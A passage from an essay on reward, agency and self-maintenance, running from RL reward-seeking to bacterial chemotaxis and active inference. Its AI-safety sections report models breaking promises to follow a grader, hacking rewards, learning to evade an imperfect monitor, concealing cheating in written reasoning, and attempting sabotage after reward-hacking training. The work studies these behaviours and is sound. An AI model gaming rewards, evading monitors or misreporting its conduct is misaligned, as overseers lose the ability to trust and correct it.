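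So the training reading is true of this agent, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent pursues what its reward function rewards. Someone who favours the motivational reading could reply that the agent was always pursuing reward and wrongly expected to find it at the end of the level. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because nobody can tell a game-playing network that the reward has moved. But that reply is only right if a forecast of reward guides the agent's moves, and a policy-gradient agent doesn't need one. Some policy-gradient methods train a second network to forecast reward, but they use it to calculate the updates, not to choose the moves.

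In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) concludes from such experiments that systems trained by RL often don't adopt the reward function as their goal, especially in environments unlike those they were trained in. Levine adds that a theory that could predict a system's motivations from its training would be an important advance.

### Turner's argument

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people about what these updates do. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that would reliably choose to get reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. He argues that deep RL (RL with large neural networks) will not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward.

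In Turner's example, a person trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button that delivers reward whenever it succeeds. Each press updates the robot's network, strengthening whatever led to the success, which presumably has to do with rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would press the button itself, because no earlier update strengthened a tendency to seek updates. The robot would also have a reason not to press it. Pressing the button would train it to care about the button, and a robot that wants rubbish in bins can foresee that it would then stop clearing up.

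One objection is that the robot might have been thinking about reward when it succeeded, so the update would strengthen that thought. Turner replies that if the room has blue walls, we could just as well expect training to produce a robot that seeks blue walls. But he accepts that someone who eats pizza while thinking "this is going to be so rewarding" may come to care more about reward itself. On his account, what an agent comes to want depends partly on what it was already thinking about when it received the reward.

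He also regards reward as a schedule of changes to the agent, not as an expression of how good an outcome is. His view is compatible with the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, since the same rewards can rank policies correctly and still train an agent to pursue something else, as the coin game shows.

Turner has narrowed the argument twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the general claim that a policy-gradient update reinforces the computations that preceded the reward, and said instead that it makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. This seems to me a larger concession than it looks, because many different changes inside a network could make the same action more likely, and the argument about the button depends on which change occurs. In September 2023 he added that the essay concerns *model-free* policy-gradient methods, in which the agent doesn't use a model of the world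 to predict the results of its actions.

### Planners and selection

Turner's restriction leaves out the planning robot from the first section, which is designed to pursue reward by forecasting the reward of each route and taking the best one. Turner says that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, also pursues reward by design, but he doubts that real training produces anything like it. Proofs that RL finds the best policy typically assume that the agent tries everything often enough. If those proofs applied to people, he observes, our own learning could make us cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

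A planner, however, doesn't have to try the drug. If it knows how its reward works, it can forecast the result of pressing the button without ever pressing it. It will then press the button if it scores possible futures by forecast reward, but not if it scores them by the amount of rubbish in bins. Planning therefore lets an agent pursue reward deliberately, but a planner need not do so.

Another reply to Turner is that training keeps whatever earns reward, so we might expect it to favour agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected animals for fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness, as with the simulated bird that mostly sought variety. He adds that if reward comes only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training equally favours agents that seek red objects and agents that seek reward.

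That answer works only while the goal and the reward coincide. If the program that scores a model's work gives the point to a wrong answer on 10 of 100 tasks, a model that always does the task properly earns 90 points, and one that always does what the program rewards earns 100. Turner allowed that training on many kinds of task might strengthen thoughts about reward, since they could help with both mazes and sonnets, while skill at mazes helps only with mazes. He also said that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, which has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward.

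*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum 2026) analyses the incentives when a model gains reward for completing a mission and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose success brings a reward of 1, and the model succeeds 40% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time by breaking them. If the monitor catches a fifth of violations and the penalty is 2, the average penalty for breaking the rules is 0.4. Breaking them then yields 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, against 0.4 for keeping them. Baum argues that training then favours treating rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want, and that further training can make this worse by teaching the model to evade the monitor. This explains why violations might spread, but it leaves open whether the model is pursuing reward, because the same updates would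 also strengthen a mere habit of ignoring the rule.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Unlike the coin-game agent, a language model can learn through text that its reward has moved. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used this in their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call the automated process that scores a model's work its *grader*, and measure *reward-seeking* by how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

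The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

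Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents had to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things, because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. In a pilot, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would support EU law. When the grader and the leadership want different things, a model that follows the grader can't be doing so to serve the leadership.

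Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. In the o3 run, the tendency to side with the grader also grew in conflicts over trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and EU law, so it had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

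This supports a motivational reading much better than the coin game could. The researchers set what the grader supposedly rewarded before they looked at the behaviour, the behaviour changed when the model's belief about the grader changed, and a simple habit of breaking promises would not have produced the gap. When a user wanted a random odd number, one late version of the model noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers and returned 4.

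But following a grader is not quite the same as wanting reward. The measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified. The models also didn't need to receive any reward during the test. A learned habit of working out what a grader would like and doing it could produce the same figures. Policy-gradient training would strengthen that habit in the way Turner described for the person thinking about reward over pizza. At least for these versions of o3, the result therefore counts against his forecast that reward would be at most a secondary concern. His account of how reward changes an agent may still explain the result.

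### Inside the model and in its written reasoning

Researchers can also look for a representation of the grader inside a model. Højmark and colleagues summarise two findings from Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found an internal representation of the grader, and intervening against it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The second finding matters more here because it indicates that the representation helped the model earn reward and was not just a by-product.

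A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the reward process could see the model's reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating became 61% less frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the reward process, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Reward had evidently changed what the model wrote about its conduct without improving that conduct, so a model's silence about the grader is poor evidence that it is ignoring the grader.

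### Cheating without seeking reward

Cheating alone is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, which is earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is given. A model might have learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" without considering the grader, while a reward-seeker might behave well because it expects good behaviour to earn reward.

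*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains that in some of the games, the models found an exploit by chance, were rewarded for using it and then used it more and more. This is the same kind of update as the corridor robot's. It doesn't require a model to want reward at the start, and it leaves open whether the model comes to want reward later.

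There may be other explanations. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that the reasoning of models that misreport their work often shows no plan to deceive. Across many models, those that cheated more also made up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a nonexistent software tool. A general readiness to produce something plausible could explain this correlation, but so could differences between developers.

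An Anthropic experiment suggests that a model can learn different things from the same reward. Hubinger and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking and trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks. It learned to hack, but it also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage, none of which the tasks called for. The blogger thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, quotes a finding that this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training presented hacking as acceptable, though the model still learned to hack. What the model learned from the reward therefore depended on how it understood the rewarded act. This is hard to reconcile with Sripada's claim that the reward function fixes an agent's aims, at least for systems trained in this way.

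Reward can apparently also instil better tendencies. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic situations that called for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. But a capable reward-seeker might also do well on such tests if it could tell what they rewarded. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks, and the same doubt applies. To find out whether they care about the task or have become better at anticipating graders, researchers would have to change the models' beliefs about the grader, as with o3.

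The evidence so far supports different answers for different systems. The coin-game agent pursued something that had accompanied its reward, and late versions of o3 often followed their grader. Some models may do neither and mainly repeat what worked. Apollo Research lists an October 2026 paper whose title adds another possibility, that the language model GLM-5.3 "Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior". A model that does this could earn reward to protect its existing aims, much as Turner's robot would leave the button alone to keep caring about rubbish.

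### Minimal agency and acting for reasons

A trained system might be an agent even if we can't tell what it is pursuing. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), the philosopher Patrick Butlin assumes that agency comes in several forms and argues that artificial RL systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form. He also argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

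On this view, the coin-game agent could be a minimal agent even though it runs past the coin. The planning robot does more, because it turns left or right based on where it expects each move to lead. We can therefore give its reason for moving without making one up.

Training without reward can produce the same update. Suppose an engineer trains another robot to copy a teacher who always goes right. The usual update for copying raises the score by step size × (1 − p), which takes s from 0 to 0.5, exactly as the reward of 1 did. But the copying robot's update doesn't depend on what happens after it goes right. If the engineer moves the charger to the other end, its training stays the same until the teacher changes direction, while the rewarded robot's training changes as soon as its moves stop leading to the charger. If that difference makes the rewarded robot a better candidate for agency,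 the reason is that it learns from the outcomes of its own actions, and the reward number is only the means by which it does so.

A robot could also learn from outcomes without any reward. It could wander the corridor, record where each move leads, and then search its record for a route to a square the engineer has marked as the destination. It would go right because that leads to the charger, which is as good a reason as the planning robot has. The robot would not compare any quantities. One could describe the mark as a reward of 1 for arriving, but almost any behaviour can be described that way.

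Butlin's conclusions therefore seem to require something weaker than reward maximisation. Minimal agency plausibly depends on whether the results of a system's actions change how it acts, and acting for reasons on whether it chooses actions by their expected results. Both still require a standard for success and failure. An engineer set that standard for the planning robot and the robot with the marked square.

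## Living cells and agency as self-maintenance

An engineer decided that reaching the charger counts as success for the corridor robot, but nobody set such a standard for a bacterium. The bacterium swims towards sugar and dies if it finds none, whatever an observer thinks of its performance. Organisational accounts of agency start from this difference and hold that a bacterium is an agent, with standards of its own, because its activity keeps it in existence.

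### A bacterium that makes its own parts

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for what a living cell does. A bacterium's chemical reactions produce its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that the reactions need. These reactions mainly produce the bacterium itself, unlike a car factory, which produces cars.

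This idea is hard to state in a way that applies only to living things. According to *A Tale of Two Principles*, Varela's version doesn't clearly distinguish a cell from the water cycle or from a candle flame, whose heat melts the wax that feeds it. Montevil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, proposed a stricter version that separates processes from constraints. Processes are changes in the system, such as chemical reactions. A constraint affects a process but stays the same while that process runs. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* gives the example of an enzyme, which speeds up a reaction without being fundamentally altered by it.

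Suppose an enzyme speeds up the reaction that makes membrane material. The membrane then depends on the enzyme. The membrane is also a constraint, because it stops the enzyme's ingredients from drifting away, so the enzyme depends on the membrane too. A set of constraints has *closure* when each one depends on another in the set and helps to produce another. A candle lacks closure. Its wick constrains the flame by guiding the melted wax, but the flame doesn't make the wick.

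Barandiaran and colleagues built their definition of agency on the same tradition. They set three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient:

- *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system at least sometimes changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other.
- *Normativity*: it makes these changes according to a standard that comes from the system itself.

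A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane, drives the rotating filaments (flagella) that move it, and needs the sugar to keep its chemistry running. A cell that gains or loses water by passive osmosis may benefit, but it isn't acting, because its organisation does not bring the exchange about. But an agent doesn't have to supply the energy for its actions. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small wing movements.

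Barandiaran and colleagues then describe a system that would meet these conditions: a network in which every process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and in which any process would run down if cut off from the rest. Such a system is an agent with respect to a particular way of interacting with its surroundings if it adjusts that interaction in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. Its standard comes from the danger of running down, since a bacterium that does nothing falls apart, whereas a rock does not need to act to remain a rock. They conclude that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency, which rules out the standard RL agent.

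### Finding food without a reward

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated bacteria whose chemistry steers them directly. *Chemotaxis* is movement towards or away from chemicals. Each bacterium contains a catalyst that turns two resources, one supplying material and the other energy, into more of the same catalyst. The catalyst steadily breaks down. Like *E. coli*, the bacteria swim in straight runs and sometimes tumble, which points them in a random new direction. The chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst.

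Suppose, to simplify, that a tenth of the catalyst breaks down at each step. In a poor spot, each unit of catalyst makes 0.05 new units per step, so the total falls by 5% a step and halves in about 14 steps. As it falls, the bacterium tumbles less, and its long straight runs carry it away. In a rich spot, each unit makes 0.15 new units, so the total grows by 5% a step until the bacterium tumbles so often that it hardly moves. The bacterium therefore keeps wandering while its catalyst is declining and settles where the catalyst can grow. If the catalyst ever runs out, food cannot restart the reaction, because making new catalyst requires some existing catalyst.

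The program contains no reward, no stored values and no dedicated food sensor. Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these simulated bacteria evenly over a square world and varied the chemicals in it.

| Chemicals in the world | What the bacteria did |
|---|---|
| One source of both resources | Wandered at random, then gathered at the source |
| The same source, plus a second usable pair of resources everywhere | Mostly stayed where they were |
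| Two sources of different resources, and later a chemical that made one pair unusable | Gathered at both, then stopped gathering at the unusable one |
| Resources everywhere, and later a toxin concentrated in one area | Moved away from the toxin |
| A source that was useless without an ingredient found only along the opposite edge | Gathered at the source only after picking up the ingredient |
| Two resources increasing in different directions, plus a toxin | Gathered where the combination let their chemistry run well |

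The toxin interferes with the production of catalyst, so the bacteria near it tumble less and swim away, even though nothing in the program labels the toxin as bad. Egbert and colleagues point out that a cell working this way could respond sensibly to a chemical that neither it nor its ancestors had ever encountered. It could even approach a mixture of two chemicals that nourish it together but poison it separately.

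We can still describe these bacteria as maximising reward. The amount of catalyst doesn't fit as the reward, because in the second experiment the bacteria settled for adequate food although there was more at the source. A reward of 1 for having enough catalyst fits better, but we would be choosing it after seeing the result. Only the descriptive reading is available here, because we know from the program that no reward shaped the bacteria or guides them.

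The simulation is a proof of concept, not a model of how real bacteria steer. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* approaches some chemicals it can't metabolise and ignores some that it metabolises extensively, which suggests that dedicated sensors guide it. Researchers have since found that metabolism also influences movement in several species, including *E. coli*. Fumarate, a product of its metabolism, acts directly on the flagellar motor and makes tumbling more likely, as the catalyst does in the simulation. When Egbert and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested whether this effect produces chemotaxis. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, later found that simple forms of steering by metabolism alone and by the surroundings alone each fail to prolong survival in some situations. A simple switch between the two can be enough to combine them.

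The simulated bacteria also don't fully produce themselves. The programmers supplied the membrane, chose the reaction rates and linked the catalyst to tumbling. If they had reversed that link, the bacteria would have lingered where they were starving. The chemistry determines which places are good for a bacterium, but it doesn't by itself make the bacterium go to them.

### Tracing reward back to its source

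In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon use self-maintenance to explain where reward comes from. A robot's reward comes from an engineer, including any bonus for curiosity or empowerment. The homeostatic theory derives an animal's reward from setpoints, and the usual explanation of the setpoints is evolution, since animals whose bodies held sodium at a harmful level left fewer descendants.

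Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution alone can't explain setpoints. Natural selection works only on things that already survive long enough to copy themselves, with variations that the copies inherit. An evolutionary explanation therefore assumes that self-maintaining things already exist, and we still have to explain those. Evolution also has no goals, so it can't be an agent that gives animals their standards.

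In their view, starting with a self-copying molecule such as RNA doesn't help. That relies on an improbable accident (Francis Crick called the origin of life "almost a miracle"), and a molecule carries information only for a system that can read it. We also can't start with just any process driven by a flow of energy. A candle flame keeps itself going for a while, but it uses up the wax it depends on.

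Their proposed stopping point is the *autogen*, a hypothetical chemical system resembling a virus that needs no host. It combines two processes, each of which would soon stop without the other. In one, catalysts help produce each other, but only while they stay close together and have ingredients. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a container, but only while there are enough of them. In an autogen, the catalytic reactions also produce the molecules that form the container, so containers tend to form where catalysis is fastest. The container then keeps the catalysts together. If it breaks, catalysis makes more material and the container forms again.

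These repairs preserve a relationship between the two processes rather than any particular molecule. Hamidi and Deacon argue that this gives the autogen a clear boundary and a standard of its own, because it can succeed or fail at persisting. It can also pass the relationship on when it reproduces, so evolution can act on it. On their account, genes came later, as a store of information for a system that could already read it.

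They acknowledge that they have not shown how a process like this could start Darwinian selection in a brain, which they would need to show to connect the process with learning during an animal's life. They offer a template in which two self-undermining processes restrain each other, and suggest metabolism and nerve signalling as one place to look for it. They also accept that their minimal notion of agency is not enough to explain human agency, since it doesn't cover the step from single cells to many-celled bodies, let alone nervous systems, but they call it a necessary basis for any theory that explains human agency.

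The regress does not fully support that claim of necessity. It shows that any full history of animal reward must include self-maintaining things, but not that they are what makes a reward a standard. A rival approach takes an organism's standards from its evolutionary history, without treating evolution as an agent. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (Cuciniello, 2026) illustrates this approach with a viable goat born with two legs. The goat is defective by the standard of its ancestry, because goats evolved to have four. An organisational account gives no obvious reason to call it defective as long as it keeps itself going. The regress therefore ends at the autogen only if we assume that a standard must come from the system it applies to.

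### One point for every moment alive

An RL researcher can reply that survival is easy to write as a reward. We give the agent 1 for every moment it is alive and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cell that lives for ever collects 10. If it has a 5% chance of dying after each step, its expected total is

1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.9,

and at a 10% chance the total falls to 5.3. The reward therefore ranks safer policies above riskier ones. A learner that maximised it might discover feeding, resting and keeping away from toxins without a separate reward for any of them, like Silver and colleagues' kitchen robot.

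The discount factor needs some care because it can change which option an agent prefers. Ten guaranteed steps followed by death are worth 6.5, while a gamble with a 60% chance of living for ever and a 40% chance of dying at once is worth 6, so an agent with this reward would take the ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would take the gamble, which would be worth 60, while the ten steps would be worth 9.6.

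So the reply works for behaviour. But suppose the engineer changes the reward to −1 for every moment the robot stays alive. The same algorithm would learn equally well to drive the robot off the edge of a table. Nothing about the robot makes the positive reward right and the negative one wrong. A bacterium has no such number to change. If we altered its chemistry so that it swam away from food, it would starve, and the alteration would have harmed it by the same standard that applied before the change.

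A survival reward also needs a rule for deciding when the agent is alive. For a robot, the engineer could choose "the battery isn't empty" or "the wheels still turn". On the organisational account, a cell is alive as long as its processes keep one another going. The reward of 1 can't replace that account, because nobody can calculate the reward without this rule or some substitute.

In most simulations, when a robot dies, the program resets it and the policy starts another run with everything it has learned. A bacterium that starves, by contrast, loses the processes that moved it. This is why Barandiaran and colleagues want models of agency to include how an agent's actions affect its ability to keep acting.

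A defender of reward might answer that survival "counts for" a bacterium only in the sense that the bacterium persists if it does some things and falls apart if it does others. This is partly right, because a hurricane also needs warm water to persist, and no description of a cell's chemistry shows that the cell minds dying. But the organisational account explains why survival is a better candidate for the cell's own standard than any other outcome we might attach a number to. A cell that fails at anything else can try again only if it is still alive. This reason for choosing survival doesn't depend on a designer's wishes, but it doesn't prove that survival matters to the cell.

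### Judging agency from a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that a system has agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices that they regard as arbitrary. They split the 2009 definition into four conditions by separating adaptation from norms, and argue that each condition requires such a choice.

To apply the condition of individuality, we have to draw a boundary around the agent. If a learning program uses a neural network, the agent might be the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice can change which policy is optimal. Similarly, we can ask whether the sugar a bacterium has just absorbed is part of the bacterium.

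The system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't. Abel and colleagues, however, draw on work showing that whether a causal model identifies an agent can depend on which variables it includes. For example, if we describe Egbert's bacteria only by their position and the local food, the food seems to determine where they stop. If we add the catalyst, something inside the bacteria seems to determine it.

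Goals present the same difficulty as the pacing robot example, because any behaviour fits some goal, even a rock rolling downhill. We therefore need a principle for picking out meaningful goals, such as simplicity or usefulness in prediction, and Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A robot that turns left at a red light and right at a blue one adapts if we count changes in its movements, but not if we count only changes in the rule it follows, because that rule stays the same.

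They present this as a philosophical argument, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof for later work.

The 2009 paper, published sixteen years earlier, contains a possible reply. If self-production determines what belongs to the system, no observer has to draw the boundary. Sugar in the surrounding water affects the bacterium but doesn't depend on it, so the sugar is outside. The membrane both depends on the cell's reactions and supports them, so it is part of the cell. Bohr's stick doesn't fall apart when the person lets go of it, so by this test it is never part of the person, however they use it. Montevil and Mossio likewise offer closure as a practical tool for marking the boundaries between interacting living systems. Barandiaran and colleagues hope for a definition that would go further and identify the system, its surroundings and its norms almost automatically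 from a model with unlabelled variables.

They have not reached that point, and the dependence test may give more than one answer. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, allow that a symbiosis or an ecosystem might have closure. A gut bacterium could then be both a self-maintaining system and part of a larger one. The test also depends on timescale, because an enzyme stays the same during one reaction but eventually wears out. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses whether to treat a change as the system adjusting an interaction or as part of the interaction. They therefore agree with much of what Abel and colleagues later argued about the source of action.

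Self-production accounts better for goals and adaptation, because it supplies the principle that Abel and colleagues say we need. A goal is the system's own if failing to achieve it would cause the network to run down, and a change is adaptive if it helps to prevent that. By this test, rolling downhill is not a rock's own goal, because the rock would still exist if it stayed put.

Abel and colleagues could respond that using self-production as the test is itself a choice of frame. But every definition involves such a choice. Once biologists have chosen what "mammal" means, whether a whale is a mammal doesn't depend on the observer. Frame-dependence is a serious problem for the organisational account only if observers who accept the same definition can still reach different conclusions about the same system. Apparently they can disagree in this way about the source of an action. Observers'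 choices of scale and timescale seem less of a problem, because an observer who studies the gut bacterium and one who studies the whole animal are asking about different systems.

### Organisms that don't preserve themselves

A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, a Pacific salmon dies after spawning, and a hunger striker refuses food. If an agent's standard is its own continuation, these look like failures. The 2009 definition may even imply that they aren't actions, although a hunger strike is about as clear a case of deliberate action as we could find. Under that definition, a system is an agent in a particular interaction only if its adjustments help maintain some of its own processes, and fasting does not seem to maintain the striker.

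One response is to look at a larger system. A bee's sting protects its colony, and the colony may maintain itself even though the bee doesn't. Mossio and Bich are open to closure above the level of the organism, so this response fits their view, but it changes the subject from the bee's agency to the colony's.

Another response is that people maintain more than their bodies. Barandiaran and colleagues never restricted their definition to metabolism, and they suggest that habits, patterns of brain activity and social practices can also sustain themselves. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) continues this approach and understands agency as organised autonomy in purposive systems from the protocell to the human being. On this view, the hunger striker might be maintaining a commitment even though doing so harms the body.

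This response would be as empty as the egoist's warm feeling if the fast were our only evidence for the commitment. But under the organisational account we can look for other evidence, because the parts of a self-maintaining network should support one another and fade when separated. If someone's coffee and cigarette habits form such a network, each prompting the other, then giving up coffee should weaken the smoking too, even if nobody has mentioned cigarettes. If the smoking doesn't weaken, the two habits were separate.

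Cuciniello finds a related tension within the organisational account. One version is based on maintaining a stable organisation, which Cuciniello thinks is compatible with ordinary mechanical causes but reduces an organism's purposes to physiological self-maintenance. This leaves out much of biology. A tadpole, for example, changes its organisation when it absorbs its tail and turns into a frog. Another version also counts regulated change as purposive, so it can cover development, but Cuciniello argues that it struggles to remain naturalistic. It would have to explain what the tadpole is maintaining, or aiming at, while so much of it changes.

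López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, respond by distinguishing four properties that are often all called "agency". A system has *autonomy* if it regenerates the constraints that make it what it is, and *goal-directedness* if it tends to keep itself viable. It has *agency* only if it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. It has *open-endedness* if it can rebuild the norms that define its future viability. They regard persistence as far too weak a test, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats can show stable or recurrent behaviour.

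On this scheme, Egbert's bacteria would probably not be agents, since they change course only after the level of their catalyst has begun to fall. The hunger striker could be an agent, because someone who anticipates the effects of a fast can choose it to serve a norm other than bodily survival. However, López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their measures of these properties as provisional, so it is too early to say how well the scheme sorts real cases.

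Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, also denies that agency is essentially a drive for self-preservation at any cost, at least in a narrow sense of "self". Kiefer puts openness to change at the centre of life instead. This makes self-sacrifice less puzzling, but it is less precise than the original standard, because checking whether a bacterium is still alive is much easier than checking whether a person has preserved a self in some wider sense.

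### Artificial agents with nothing to maintain

The opposite objection is that some systems seem to be agents without maintaining themselves. A chess program looks ahead and picks a move because of where it leads. The planning robot in the corridor turns round when its reward moves. Neither repairs or produces any of its own parts.

Barandiaran and colleagues allow that something non-living could be an agent, but they think we usually call robots agents only because their parts move around as a unit and do something that a designer finds useful. If a robot returns to its charger whenever its battery is low, its behaviour helps to keep it running, which brings it a little closer to the bacterium. But if it fails to reach the charger, its motors and circuits stay intact, and someone can recharge it a year later. A robot that had to keep rebuilding its own motors and circuits, and used them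 to find the materials, would be a much better candidate for agency. Mossio and Bich think closure is highly unlikely outside biology.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, object to artificial agency on broader grounds. They argue that an algorithm's rules already define every problem that can arise in its world, while an organism must first work out what is relevant to it. They conclude that natural agency is not computation. But they say the rules may define a problem either explicitly or implicitly, which makes the claim hard to test. Whatever new problem a program solved, one could say afterwards that its rules had implicitly defined it.

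More recent responses emphasise the body. Kiefer argues that in a living thing the physical processes that keep it alive also carry out its thinking, so neither can continue without the other, whereas a digital program suppresses the random fluctuations of its hardware and doesn't depend on any particular machine. Kiefer infers that simulated agents have no motivation of their own and that we should therefore expect failures such as reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot that receives reward when its sensors register no mess might avoid looking at messy rooms. But such failures are weak evidence for a difference between machines and living things, because animals also pursue a signal in place of what it normally indicates, as when they work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

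Hamidi and Deacon draw a similar conclusion about RL. They argue that if reward ultimately rests on evolution or bodily regulation, a formal theory of the agent must describe an embodied agent that has something to lose. This is a reasonable demand on a theory of animals, but it doesn't follow for the corridor robot, because an engineer supplied its reward and we can explain its behaviour completely without mentioning a body at risk.

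Butlin's minimal agency and the organisational account therefore differ less about the robot than they seem to. Both are consistent with the claims that the robot chooses moves by their expected results and that someone else set its standard. They differ on whether the robot has a goal at all, given that nothing goes wrong *for the robot* when it never reaches the charger.

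## A forager modelled without reward

A hungry forager stands at a junction between two arms of a maze. One arm contains food and the other is empty, and the food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A sign behind the forager shows which arm has the food. The forager has two moves, and it can't leave an arm once it has entered. It does best to read the sign first and then enter the arm with the food.

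Walking to the sign brings no food and takes the forager away from both arms. Several accounts of agency are meant to explain, without starting from a reward, why it goes there.

### Risk and ambiguity

*Active inference* is a theory of perception and action based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. According to that principle, we can describe everything a thinking system does as improving the fit between its surroundings and its internal model of them. An active-inference agent has a model of what its actions lead to and a *preference distribution*, which gives a high probability to the observations it prefers. It favours plans with a low *expected free energy*:

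expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the distance between what the agent expects to observe under a plan and what it prefers to observe. Ambiguity is how unpredictable its observations would be even if it knew the true state of the world. In symbols,

risk = Σ Q(o) log₂ [Q(o) / P(o)]

ambiguity = Σ Q(s) H(o | s)

Here Q is the probability the agent assigns to each observation o or state s under the plan, and P(o) is the preferred probability of o. H(o | s) is the uncertainty about the observation given the state, which is 0 bits if the state determines the observation and 1 bit if two observations are equally likely. Some versions measure risk over states instead of observations, and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) explains when one can replace the other.

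Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, analyse almost the same task as the forager's, with cheese in one arm, an electric shock in the other and an agent that looks only one move ahead. They model being in an arm as a single state in which both outcomes are equally likely. The sign has two possible states, each with a definite reading. If the forager's preferences are 0.5 for food, 0.2 for each of the sign's two readings and 0.1 for an empty arm, this model gives the following costs in bits.

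| First move | Expected observation | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an arm | Food or nothing, equally likely | 1.16 | 1 | 2.16 |
| Read the sign | "Left" or "right", equally likely | 1.32 | 0 | 1.32 |

If only risk counted, the forager would gamble on an arm, but adding ambiguity makes reading the sign the better choice. If the sign reads "left", risk and ambiguity add up to 1 bit for entering the left arm, 2.32 bits for reading the sign again and 3.32 bits for entering the right arm. The forager takes the option with the lowest total, so it goes left and eats.

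This result depends on how we describe the arms. If the food is already in one of them, its location is part of the state, and entering an arm reveals that location as well as the sign does. Ambiguity is then 0 for both moves, and a forager that looks one move ahead enters an arm, which scores 1.16 (lower is better). With these preferences, a forager that fixes both moves in advance also enters an arm first. To visit the sign first, it needs a plan in which the second move depends on what the sign shows. Following the sign then scores 1.32 + 1 = 2.32 in total, whereas entering an arm immediately and staying there scores 3.32 on average.

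*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes a version of active inference that plans in this way. According to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), the standard algorithm can find the reward-maximising action only when it plans one move ahead, while the sophisticated version can find it when planning any finite number of moves ahead.

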